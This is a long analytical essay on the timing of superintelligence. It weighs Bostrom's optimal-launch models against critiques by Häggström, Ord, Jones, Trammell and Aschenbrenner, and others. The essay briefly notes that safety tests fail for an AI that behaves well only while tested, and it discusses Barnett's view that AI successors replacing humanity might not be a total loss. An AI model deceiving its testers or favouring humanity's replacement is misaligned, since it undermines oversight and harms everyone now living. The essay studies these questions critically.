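The models so far assume that superintelligence is already available. In a longer model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build a deployable system from any pause before it is deployed widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it and use it to help them, and to slow down later as the easy problems run out.

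In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years after the system is built, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. Almost half the risk is therefore gone after sixteen months. Halving the remaining risk would take decades in some scenarios.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent risk, the system is five years away, and safety work before then lowers the risk by 5 percent a year. If nobody can change the date at which the system is ready, it is best to pause for sixteen months once it is, and launch with a risk of about 20 percent. If developers could build it immediately, the best plan in the model is to do so, pause for the same sixteen months and launch with a risk of about 26 percent, accepting six more percentage points of risk to launch five years earlier. At an initial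 risk of 80 percent, the best launch date is about two years after the system would have been ready anyway.

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the capability quickly and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it at scale.

The case for a late pause is plausible, since engineers can test an actual aircraft in ways they cannot test a sketch. But the length of the pause depends largely on Bostrom's assumptions. When the date of the system is fixed, his table has 44 nonzero pauses, and 32 of them end exactly when one of his assumed periods of safety progress ends. If the rapid safety progress lasted three years instead of sixteen months, many of the best pauses would be longer.

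The model also assumes that the only harm from hurrying to build the system is the loss of safety work that people would have done in the meantime. But a laboratory in a hurry might also build a less safe system, or finish with rivals so close behind that it can't pause. Bostrom says that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months. That might allow a pause of a few months, but not one of sixteen unless competitors or governments agreed to pause too. He also lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire.

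### Doubts about the medicine and the death rate

The basic model assumes that a successful launch immediately gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom points out that many new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world, though he says this about AI that falls short of superintelligence. But a ten-year delay between the launch and the treatments would, by itself, barely change the 18.6 percent risk at which people should launch, because people would die during that delay whether the launch came early or late.

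Doubt about whether the treatments will arrive has little effect by itself. Suppose success has only a one in ten chance of bringing 1,400 years of life, and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. The average is still 176 years, so under the basic model it is best to launch once the risk falls to about 15 percent. With a 3 percent time preference added, it is best to wait until the risk falls to 2.5 percent, which takes almost twenty years if it starts at 20 percent. So someone who favours speed has to be fairly confident about the medicine or care nearly as much about life in the year 3000 as about life next year.

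The exact figure of 1,400 years matters less, because c would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent if lifespans became unlimited. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the figure was arbitrary, and Bostrom partly agreed.

The model's death rate before the launch is a more serious problem. At 2.5 percent a year, about 205 million people would die annually, more than three times the actual number. The model gets the average remaining lifespan about right but spreads deaths evenly over time, although most deaths come late in life. A decision about whether to wait one more year depends on how many people would die in that year.

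With the actual death rate of about 0.75 percent, the same formula makes it best to launch when the risk falls to 6 percent instead of 18.6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eleven years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but correcting the death rate still changes the answer more than time preference or risk aversion does in Bostrom's table. The correction weakens the case for launching within a few years, even for someone who cares only about people now living.

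Other research might also find a way to slow ageing, which would give people more time to wait for superintelligence. Bostrom says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in fifty years. Another reader objected that the paper treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates its probability. In reply to a related comment, Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay, but said that progress so far has been slow.

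### Nobody knows how fast the risk is falling

People would also need to know the current risk and how fast safety work reduces it. The best time to launch depends heavily on that rate. In the basic model, if the risk today is 50 percent, the best choice is to launch at once if safety work lowers the risk by 1 percent a year, and to wait more than nine years if it lowers it by 10 percent a year. Nobody can measure the rate well enough to tell which is right, since the catastrophe has never happened.

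Bostrom addresses part of this by adding safety tests. The developers start by assigning equal probability to seven possible levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent. They test the system each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing equals the risk at that moment, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Developers can use these tests to identify a very dangerous system, but not to reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

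Even such weak tests improve the decision, because the developers can launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years and raises the risk slightly. But the developers in this model are still assumed to know how fast safety work reduces the risk and how likely a dangerous system is to fail a test. The second assumption would not hold for a system that behaved well only during tests.

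People can also affect the rate of safety progress. If the risk today is 50 percent, raising that rate from 1 to 10 percent a year increases life expectancy in the basic model from 700 years to about 910. This is a strong reason to spend more on safety research, even for someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible.

### Whether only existing people count

The mathematician Olle Häggström writes that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he attacks Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal view for later, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and, if anyone objects, say he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially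 if superintelligence might arrive before the second paper is published.

He also complains that in some versions of the model, launching immediately is optimal at a 95 percent risk. That is true, but in the basic model it happens only when safety work makes no progress and waiting therefore gains nothing. With a 3 percent time preference, the optimal choice in the same case is never to launch.

Häggström's other main objection is that the models measure people's well-being but mostly leave out what they want. If average people were asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, he expects few would say 95 percent or even 1 percent. He offers no survey, but many people would plausibly find the question absurd. He adds that Bostrom says nothing about asking for people's consent.

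Jan Kulveit raised a similar point in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People alive now may want their children to grow up or humanity to continue, even at some cost to themselves, and a person-affecting view could count those wishes. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and he suggests in the paper that the two concerns might roughly cancel out. That is reasonable for living relatives, but no ancestor's interests would offset those of a grandchild not yet born.

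Bostrom also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He described it as part of a more plausible mixed view, and said that complicated moral questions are easier to study a piece at a time. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but a less convincing one of the paper's unqualified conclusion that the appropriate comparison is surgery and not Russian roulette. When a reader predicted that people would quote the results as support for speeding up AI, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

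One reader tested the view by imagining that somebody could give 3 percent of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97 percent. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find it horrifying, even though it would leave survivors who could have children, while a failed launch would not. Bostrom answered that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both are reasons to care about something other than average life expectancy.

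Bostrom also pointed out that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. But someone can care much less about future generations than about the living and still favor a longer wait. The reader who proposed the bargain also recalculated the basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait eleven years instead of eight months. This would lower the chance that the launch kills everyone from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent, and they could still expect to live about 1,008 years.

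## How speeding up progress affects future generations

Bostrom's 2026 models include only people alive today. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) includes everyone who might ever live and concludes that safety matters far more than speed, though it begins with an apparently strong argument for speed.

### What delay loses and what extinction loses

Stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses the energy. Bostrom supposed that an advanced civilisation could spread through the nearest galaxies and support ten billion people around each of about 10^13 stars, or 10^23 people at a time. If each of them lived for a century, every second's delay in reaching that stage would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives. Anyone who takes an impersonal view therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up progress.

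But stars last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small part of the total. If the civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose one billionth of its value, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save as much, on average, as avoiding a delay of ten million years. Bostrom estimates that such a reduction is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

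Under the impersonal view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only deaths among people now living count, the delay must lower the risk by about three quarters of a percentage point. Even under the impersonal view, a slowdown that did not improve safety would be a loss, and a permanent ban on the necessary technology would lose nearly as much as extinction.

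The number of people cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies both losses. The comparison depends instead on how long civilisation could last. If that were only a thousand years, one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten years, and the choice between speed and safety would be much closer.

Bostrom also asked what people should do if they do not regard the absence of possible lives as a loss. If nobody alive now will live to see the galaxies settled, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each living person. Bostrom thought this was comparable in scale to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override every other cause. If medicine might keep some people alive long enough to enjoy what comes later, those people have far more to lose from extinction, but they also have to survive until then. Bostrom concluded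 that someone who cares mainly about them should emphasise fast technological development and weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that they die of old age first. His 2026 paper quantifies this trade-off.

### Advancing all progress by a year

*Astronomical Waste* assumes that, safety aside, reaching a better world sooner is good. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks whether it is good depends on how humanity ends. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he draws a curve of how well humanity is doing at each moment, so the area under it is the total value of the future. He then supposes that all progress, moral and political as well as technical, jumps a year ahead of schedule and stays a year ahead.

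If something outside human control, such as the sun burning out, ends humanity on a fixed date, a one-year jump in progress is a gain. People skip a year at today's quality of life and get an extra year at the end, when life is probably much better. But progress might itself cause extinction, for example by leading to a weapon so destructive and easy to make that humanity dies out soon after its invention. The weapon would also arrive a year early, so nobody would get the extra year.

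Suppose humanity has four years left, and the quality of life in those years is 1, 2, 3 and then 4. The table also shows what happens if progress pauses for a year.

| Change | Fixed end | End moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 (total 10) | 1, 2, 3, 4 (total 10) |
| One-year advance | 2, 3, 4, 5 (total 14) | 2, 3, 4 (total 9) |
| One-year delay | 1, 1, 2, 3 (total 7) | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 (total 11) |

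If the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 5. If the advance also brings the end forward by a year, people lose the year worth 1 and get nothing in return. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song.

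More generally, if quality of life is v0 now and v1 at the end, a short advance of length d changes the total by about

(v1 − v0) × d with a fixed end, or −v0 × d if the end moves too.

People on the advanced path could not tell from experience which case they were in, since the first three years are 2, 3 and 4 in both cases. So even strong historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives can't show that further progress will raise the total.

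An advance can still be a good bet even if the end will probably move. In the example, the advance gains 4 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if the end moves, so it raises the expected total if the chance of a fixed end is above 20 percent. In general, that chance has to exceed v0/v1, the value of life now divided by its value at the end. If life at the end were ten times as good as life now, any chance above 10 percent would be enough.

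Skipping a year is also a loss only if that year would have been good. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* notes that if animals count morally, factory farming might have made technology's effects so far extremely bad. If animal suffering made the first year in the example worth −1 instead of 1, skipping it would raise the total even though the end came sooner. Even if the first year were worth 1, someone who cared only about the average quality of the years people lived would prefer the shorter path, because its average is 3 instead of 2.5.

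Ord estimates that advancing all progress by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive. The benefit would not grow with the length of the future, because if the date of humanity's end is fixed, the advance adds only the difference in value between one late year and one present year. Reducing the risk of extinction, by contrast, is worth more the longer the future is, as in Bostrom's calculation.

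Permanently faster progress has much larger effects. Suppose people achieved in every 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101. If humanity's end came correspondingly sooner, humanity would lose about 1 percent of its future. For a future of a million years, that is nearly 10,000 years of average quality. If the date of the end were fixed, the same speed-up would be a gain as long as life at the end was better than the average over the whole future. But many discoveries that seem to speed up history permanently may only bring it forward, because somebody else would have made them later. Ord's example is farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world.

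*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that people should act as if something external will end humanity at a fixed time. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably badly governed, confined to one planet and short-lived, so most of the possible value lies in futures where humanity lasts until an external cause ends it. If both kinds of future are equally likely, it makes sense to do what works best in the more valuable kind.

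This assumes that people have equal influence over both kinds of future. But a one-year advance is worth more only if life is better at the end of the future, not if the future is longer. The same essay considers the possibility that self-inflicted endings are fifteen times as likely as external ones, in which case an advance would be worthwhile only if life at the end were more than sixteen times as good as it is now.

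Ord says that advocates of progress need to address how humanity is likely to end, and that the answer might be a reason to advance some kinds of progress and not others. He does not conclude that progress is bad. His simple model leaves out the possibility that an advance would let people skip a year's danger, or that growth would change the chance of catastrophe.

### How pure time preference hides the problem

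In many economic models, progress continues forever. If all of it arrives a year earlier, each year is as good as the following year would otherwise have been, and there is no final year to lose. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each year's benefits are taken from the following year and the debt never has to be repaid.

Pure time preference can hide the loss even when the future is finite. Suppose humanity has a hundred years left, and quality of life rises steadily from 1 to 100. If progress advances by one year but the end also comes a year sooner, each of the first 99 years is one point better, but a final year worth 100 points is lost, for a net loss of 1 point. If we discount welfare by 1 percent a year, the gains come to about 63 points and the loss to about 37, so the advance looks like a clear improvement. Even a rate of 0.1 percent turns the net loss into a gain.

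Discounting does not reduce what the people in the last year lose, but it gives their loss less weight because they come last. Ord thinks that if this were the only way to justify faster progress, it would amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". An accelerationist who accepts pure time preference can reply that this is what it means to care more about the near future. But then the case for speed depends on that preference, which most people who praise progress do not mention.

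### Whether future welfare should count for less

Economists have a better reason to discount money than to discount welfare. People will probably be richer in the future, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The usual formula, called the Ramsey rule after the economist Frank Ramsey, keeps the two reasons apart:

discount rate = δ + ηg.

Here δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent. Ord measures welfare directly, which already accounts for extra consumption being worth less to richer people, so the remaining dispute is about δ.

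The main argument for setting δ at zero is that the date of a harm or benefit has no moral importance. A toothache will hurt as much in 2126 as it does now. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later welfare less weight. At a rate of 1 percent a year, one death today counts for more than 140 deaths five hundred years from now. A government using that rate could count it as an improvement to save one person now by burying waste that would kill a hundred people in 2526.

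People often want their own treats sooner, but experiments that Ord cites found them roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits went to others, such as their children or future generations. Most decisions about humanity's long-term future concern benefits to others, so people's impatience for their own treats seems a weak reason to use a positive discount rate.

A common argument for a positive discount rate is that future people might not exist to receive the benefits. One economist surveyed in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, suggested about 0.2 percent a year to allow for catastrophe. This risk is a good reason to discount an uncertain benefit, but discounting for it isn't pure time preference. Using a fixed rate is also a mistake in this debate, because accelerationists and gradualists disagree about whether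 the pace of progress changes the risk.

A philosopher in the same survey thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people nearer and dearer to us. That seems right about our own children. But a constant discount rate also gives more weight to strangers born in 2300 than to strangers born in 2400, and the philosopher's view gives us little reason to do that.

Other people defend discounting because giving future generations' welfare equal weight seems too demanding. If a sacrifice now would make every later generation slightly better off, the total benefit could outweigh almost any sacrifice, and people might have to live in poverty for the sake of richer descendants. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves distinguishes between which outcomes are better and what people are obliged to do. Someone can therefore accept that pain in five hundred years is as bad as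 pain now and still deny that anyone must give up nearly everything to prevent it. This seems a better answer than treating the later pain as less important.

There is also a mathematical argument for discounting, which Ord traces to the economist Tjalling Koopmans. It holds that an endless future would otherwise have infinite value, making choices impossible to compare. Ord avoids this by considering only finite futures, however long. He adds that discounting wouldn't always solve the problem, because value that grew faster than the discount rate would still add up to infinity.

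Nesje and colleagues surveyed 29 philosophers and 197 economists who had published on discounting. The median rate of pure time preference was zero among philosophers and 0.5 percent among economists. Zero was the most common answer in both groups, making up 64 percent of philosophers' answers and 25 percent of economists', although a few high answers raised the averages to around 1 percent. Only 15 of the philosophers gave numbers, so their figures are less reliable. Both groups were broadly comfortable with an overall discount rate of 2 percent, which shows that people can agree on how to discount money while disagreeing on how to discount welfare.

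Bostrom's conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* requires more than rejecting pure time preference. Greaves notes that the standard model takes the number of future people as given, and that using it to compare populations of different sizes means accepting total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. Extinction would change the size of the future population more than anything else could. Someone can therefore give full weight to everyone who will ever live and still deny that having fewer people come to exist is a loss.

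### AI that replaced humanity

Someone who counts possible lives might also count nonhuman ones. Bostrom's argument is strongest if extinction leaves nothing valuable behind, as after a huge asteroid impact. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an essay on a forum about how to do the most good, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that AI is different because AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably continue to exist, and might build their own civilisation and spread through space.

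Barnett concludes that if AI killed everyone, eight billion lives would be lost, which he calls a disaster, but the whole future would not be lost. In Ord's terms, the curve would continue after the last human died, so bringing AI forward would not necessarily bring forward the end of everything valuable. On this view, the danger to people alive now has to be weighed against the benefits they might get from AI, such as better medicine.

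Barnett would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that lowered it by one. He expects nearly a billion people to die in that decade whom AI might have saved. At the current death rate, the number would be about 620 million, which is far more than the 82 million expected deaths from one percentage point of risk. He also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would not make it much less likely. Someone could accept his point about AI successors and reject both of these views.

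In a comment on the essay, Toby Tremlett objected that AI might help people kill humanity before AI could keep itself running. If someone used it to make a biological weapon that killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop working too. That would be much more like an asteroid strike than like AI taking over from humanity.

Another objection is that AI systems might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy the civilisation they built. Bostrom has called such a world "a Disneyland without children". *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records six speakers who argued that AI would make humans obsolete and succeed them, and two who argued that a world without consciousness would have no value. Barnett thinks the objection rests on an unjustified belief that biological matter has a special quality computers can't reproduce.

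But someone who thinks that computers could be conscious can still raise this objection, because they may doubt that the particular systems that replaced us would be. If there were even a 10 percent chance that those systems felt nothing, replacement would carry a 10 percent chance of the enormous loss that Bostrom had in mind. Dylan Richardson, another commenter, adds that conscious AI might have a very strange mind, perhaps one that exists only in short bursts or mostly suffers. Such a mind might never build a civilisation, or might build one that is worse than none.

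Killing eight billion people to make room for an AI civilisation would be unacceptable even if that civilisation were happy, just as a family that would be happier in your house than you are isn't entitled to kill you for it. Ord acknowledges that his framework doesn't cover moral rules of this kind, since it measures only how much value is at stake.

A commenter called Denkenberger argued that Barnett's conclusion requires AI and human futures to be almost exactly equal in value. So many future lives are possible that even a tiny proportional difference in value would outweigh the eight billion lives at stake now. This argument does not show which future is better, and for people who expect an AI civilisation to be better than ours, it would support replacing humanity with AI.

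Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone it. If humans eventually lose control anyway, prevention gains them a very short time by astronomical standards, not billions of years. Denkenberger agreed that eventual loss of control was likely, but pointed out that Barnett treated it as certain. If 10^23 lives are at stake, and a human future would be much better than an AI one, a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control permanently is still worth about 10^14 lives on average, or more than ten thousand times the present population.

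Barnett could refuse to let such small chances decide policy, and many people would agree with him. His essay argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, so governments should concentrate on effects they can foresee. But if that is the reason to ignore the distant future, he doesn't need to argue that AI successors would be valuable. His claim that AI would probably go on to build a civilisation is also a prediction about the very long run.

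Charlie Guthmann raised a related objection, writing that Barnett "can't claim cluelessness on the harms and then assume the benefits are guaranteed". Guthmann estimates that approving a new drug takes at least seven years, even if AI could invent it instantly. Barnett himself says that medical progress needs factories, supply chains and other industries as well as discoveries, which is why he wants general-purpose AI and not only medical AI. He admits that the abilities that would make such systems useful also make them dangerous.

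## Whether faster progress lowers the total risk of catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. In his first model, using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, a figure he says he made up. People can stop using the AI at any time, which ends the danger and lets them keep what they have gained.

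### What extra growth is worth

By the estimate Jones uses, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. A year of AI adds 10 percent, so it is worth the risk. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with what they consume. They should stop when

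value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk,

which here means when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How long this takes depends on η in the Ramsey rule, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. People should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way. If η is 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before. They should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

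If the risk is 2 percent a year, using the AI is as bad for the average American as losing 12 percent of consumption, and the gain is only 10 percent, so they should never start. Poorer people have more to gain. If η is 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only two and a half times their consumption. For them, the same risk is as bad as losing 5 percent of consumption, so they would still want to use the AI.

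In a second model, people take the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
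| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When η is 2 or more, consumption can add only a limited amount of welfare, so even unlimited consumption justifies little extra risk. The welfare gained from living longer is not limited in this way. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years they would lose to extinction. As in Bostrom's models, the case for taking a large risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

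With η at 2 and unlimited consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. The second result assumes that the death rate would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it a century later anyway, adopting AI now would gain only one century of longer lives, which is a poor reason to risk all the centuries after it.

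Jones also notes that his models leave out safety research, which might lower the risk and could make it best to wait. He adds that they treat a one in ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and would accept less risk than the table shows.

### Standing still is dangerous too

In Jones's models, people who do without AI face no risk of extinction. Stanford economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner object in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that stopping is safe only if no existing technology is dangerous. They argue that progress can lower the risk from existing technology by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making societies rich enough to pay for more safety.

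Suppose the world faces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year until somebody develops a technology that ends the danger. If that takes 50 years, the chance of surviving until then is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 25 years and the chance is 78 percent. If progress stops, the danger never ends, and the chance of lasting 500 years is less than 1 percent.

The same reasoning works when the danger changes over time. The cumulative risk X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, and the chance of survival is e^(−X). In the first example, X is 0.5 at the slower pace and 0.25 at the faster one. If the hazard rate depends only on which technologies exist, faster progress shortens each dangerous stage, so X falls.

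A speed-up can lower the cumulative risk while making the next few years more dangerous. Suppose the world faces a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe for ten years, then a 2 percent annual risk for another ten, after which it will be safe. The chance of surviving all twenty years is about 74 percent. Doubling the pace cuts each stage to five years and raises the chance of survival to 86 percent. But the chance of a catastrophe within the next ten years rises from about 10 percent to 14 percent, because the more dangerous stage starts sooner.

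In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses Bostrom's result that people who count only the living have more reason to hurry. By their reasoning, a 90-year-old who wanted only to avoid dying in a catastrophe would prefer slower progress, while someone who cared about humanity's long-term survival would prefer faster progress.

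The argument that faster progress lowers the total risk of catastrophe works only if the annual risk eventually becomes very small. If it falls to 0.5 percent and stays there, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any pace. Anyone who favors speed for the sake of survival needs a reason to expect that later technology will be safer, especially if technology has made the world more dangerous so far.

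### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Wealth might be that reason. An earlier version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), models a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for systems that detect new diseases. In its main simulation, the hazard rate is proportional to

A × x²,

where A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they actually consume. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the danger doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was and spend the whole gain on safety, x falls to a half and the danger halves.

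Giving up consumption hurts poor people a lot, so at first the planner accepts the danger, which rises with technology. As people get richer, giving up consumption hurts less and they have a better future to protect, so the planner spends more on safety and the danger eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. Expecting faster growth also makes the planner more careful now, because a catastrophe would destroy more.

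The danger falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival only if η is greater than 1. In Jones's models, a high η means that extra consumption is rarely worth a large risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a high η makes the planner willing to give up consumption for safety. A high η therefore supports Jones's caution but also gives some reason to expect growth to make the world safer.

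In the simulation, η is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the risk today is about 0.1 percent a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now and then declines slowly, and the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it would avoid ten years of risk at a little over 0.1 percent each. If the jump carried a one-off risk of more than about 1 percent, it would do more harm than good.

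The evidence that societies buy more safety as they get richer is weaker for extinction than for ordinary dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes standard economic models in which richer societies give safety increasing priority over growth, and considers them consistent with the data. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its total output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what the world gives up to reduce the risk, because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation and work aimed partly at smaller disasters. Low spending also fits their model, since the planner in their simulation spends nothing on safety before the risk peaks. But a careless society might spend the same amount, so we can't tell from today's low spending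 whether it will increase later.

### When hurrying adds danger

The discussion so far has covered only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk with a hazard rate that rises as a power of the speed of progress.

If the power is 1, doubling the pace doubles the yearly danger but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. Each experiment is as risky as before but happens sooner. This resembles Ord's case, in which an advance also brings humanity's end forward. If the power is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly danger and halves the number of years, so the total doubles. That might happen if hurried researchers had no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

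Return to the example with a 1 percent yearly risk and a safe technology 50 years away. Now suppose that developing the technology at the present pace adds another 0.2 percent a year, for a total of 0.1 over 50 years, and that this extra danger rises with the square of the pace. If the pace is s times the present one, the cumulative risk is

X = 0.5/s + 0.1s.

| Pace | Years needed | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
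|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present pace | 100 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 35% |
| Present pace | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 55% |
| Twice as fast | 25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 64% |
| Four times as fast | 12.5 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 59% |
| Ten times as fast | 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 35% |

The safest pace is √(0.5/0.1), or about 2.2, times the present one. At that pace the two kinds of risk are equal. A slower pace raises the state risk and a faster one raises the transition risk, in each case by more than the other risk falls. Stopping progress would remove the transition risk but leave people exposed to the state risk forever.

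If the transition risk at the present pace were 1.0 instead of 0.1, the safest pace would be about 0.7 times the present one. People would still need progress to survive, but they would be safer if it slowed down.

*Strategy* (2026), by the business publication 2PM, quotes the December 2025 version of the paper, in which the safest growth rate can be finite but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". 2PM concludes that slowing progress usually makes civilisation less safe, but this doesn't follow, because a positive safest rate might still be lower than today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do say that the safest rate "may easily be high", but whether it is higher than the present rate depends on the size of the two risks.

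### Whether safety can keep up

The planner in the 2024 model may care little about the distant future, but it decides for the whole world and counts everyone's loss, which actual governments and companies do not do. Under the formula behind the simulation, a government that counted only a tenth of the loss would tolerate roughly six times as much danger at the same level of technology, once it started spending on safety.

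Competition can also keep a rich society from buying safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the model's earliest version, one commenter pointed out that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) conclude that the danger from a race to build advanced AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as technology.

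Even under bad policy, faster progress shortens the dangerous period if society would eventually reach safety. But speed becomes harmful when protection takes a fixed number of years, however fast technology moves. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 15 years, a treaty to control it will take 20 years to negotiate, and the weapon carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year until the treaty is in force. The world is exposed for five years and has a 95 percent chance of surviving them. If technology moves twice as fast but diplomacy does not, the weapon arrives in seven and a half years, the world is exposed for twelve and a half, and the chance of survival falls to 88 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example, in which speeding up technology while safety policy stays on its old schedule makes an avoidable catastrophe certain.

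Some knowledge also comes only with time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting. If doctors give a new drug to ten times as many patients, they will find its rare side effects sooner, but they won't discover in the first year that it causes cancer after twenty years. In their model, the best protection against the worst case is a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn. They add that slower expansion can give people time to develop laws and technical remedies. But some dangers become visible only when people use the technology, which is a reason not to set the limit at zero.

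For AI, whether faster progress lowers the total risk depends heavily on what safety researchers can achieve with extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Pausing for a year at the start lowers the risk to 40 percent. The pause adds little danger because the early systems are fairly safe, and the year of safety research cuts the later danger by almost two thirds.

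Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce the 40 percent, so that figure is an assumption. A pause in which researchers learned nothing would slightly increase the risk. By the end of the 18 months, keeping the scenario's most advanced system running for another month would carry a risk of more than 40 percent, even with no further development. The model can therefore support an early pause but count strongly against a late one during which the developers keep the system running.

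### Whether money can remove the danger

Aschenbrenner published the first version of the model alone in 2020, with a danger that grew with total consumption and fell with spending on safety. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the danger comes from technology, not consumption. Making twice as many shoes would barely raise the risk of extinction, but publishing a method for making a deadly virus might raise it a great deal, even if nobody got richer. People would still know the method if they later consumed less.

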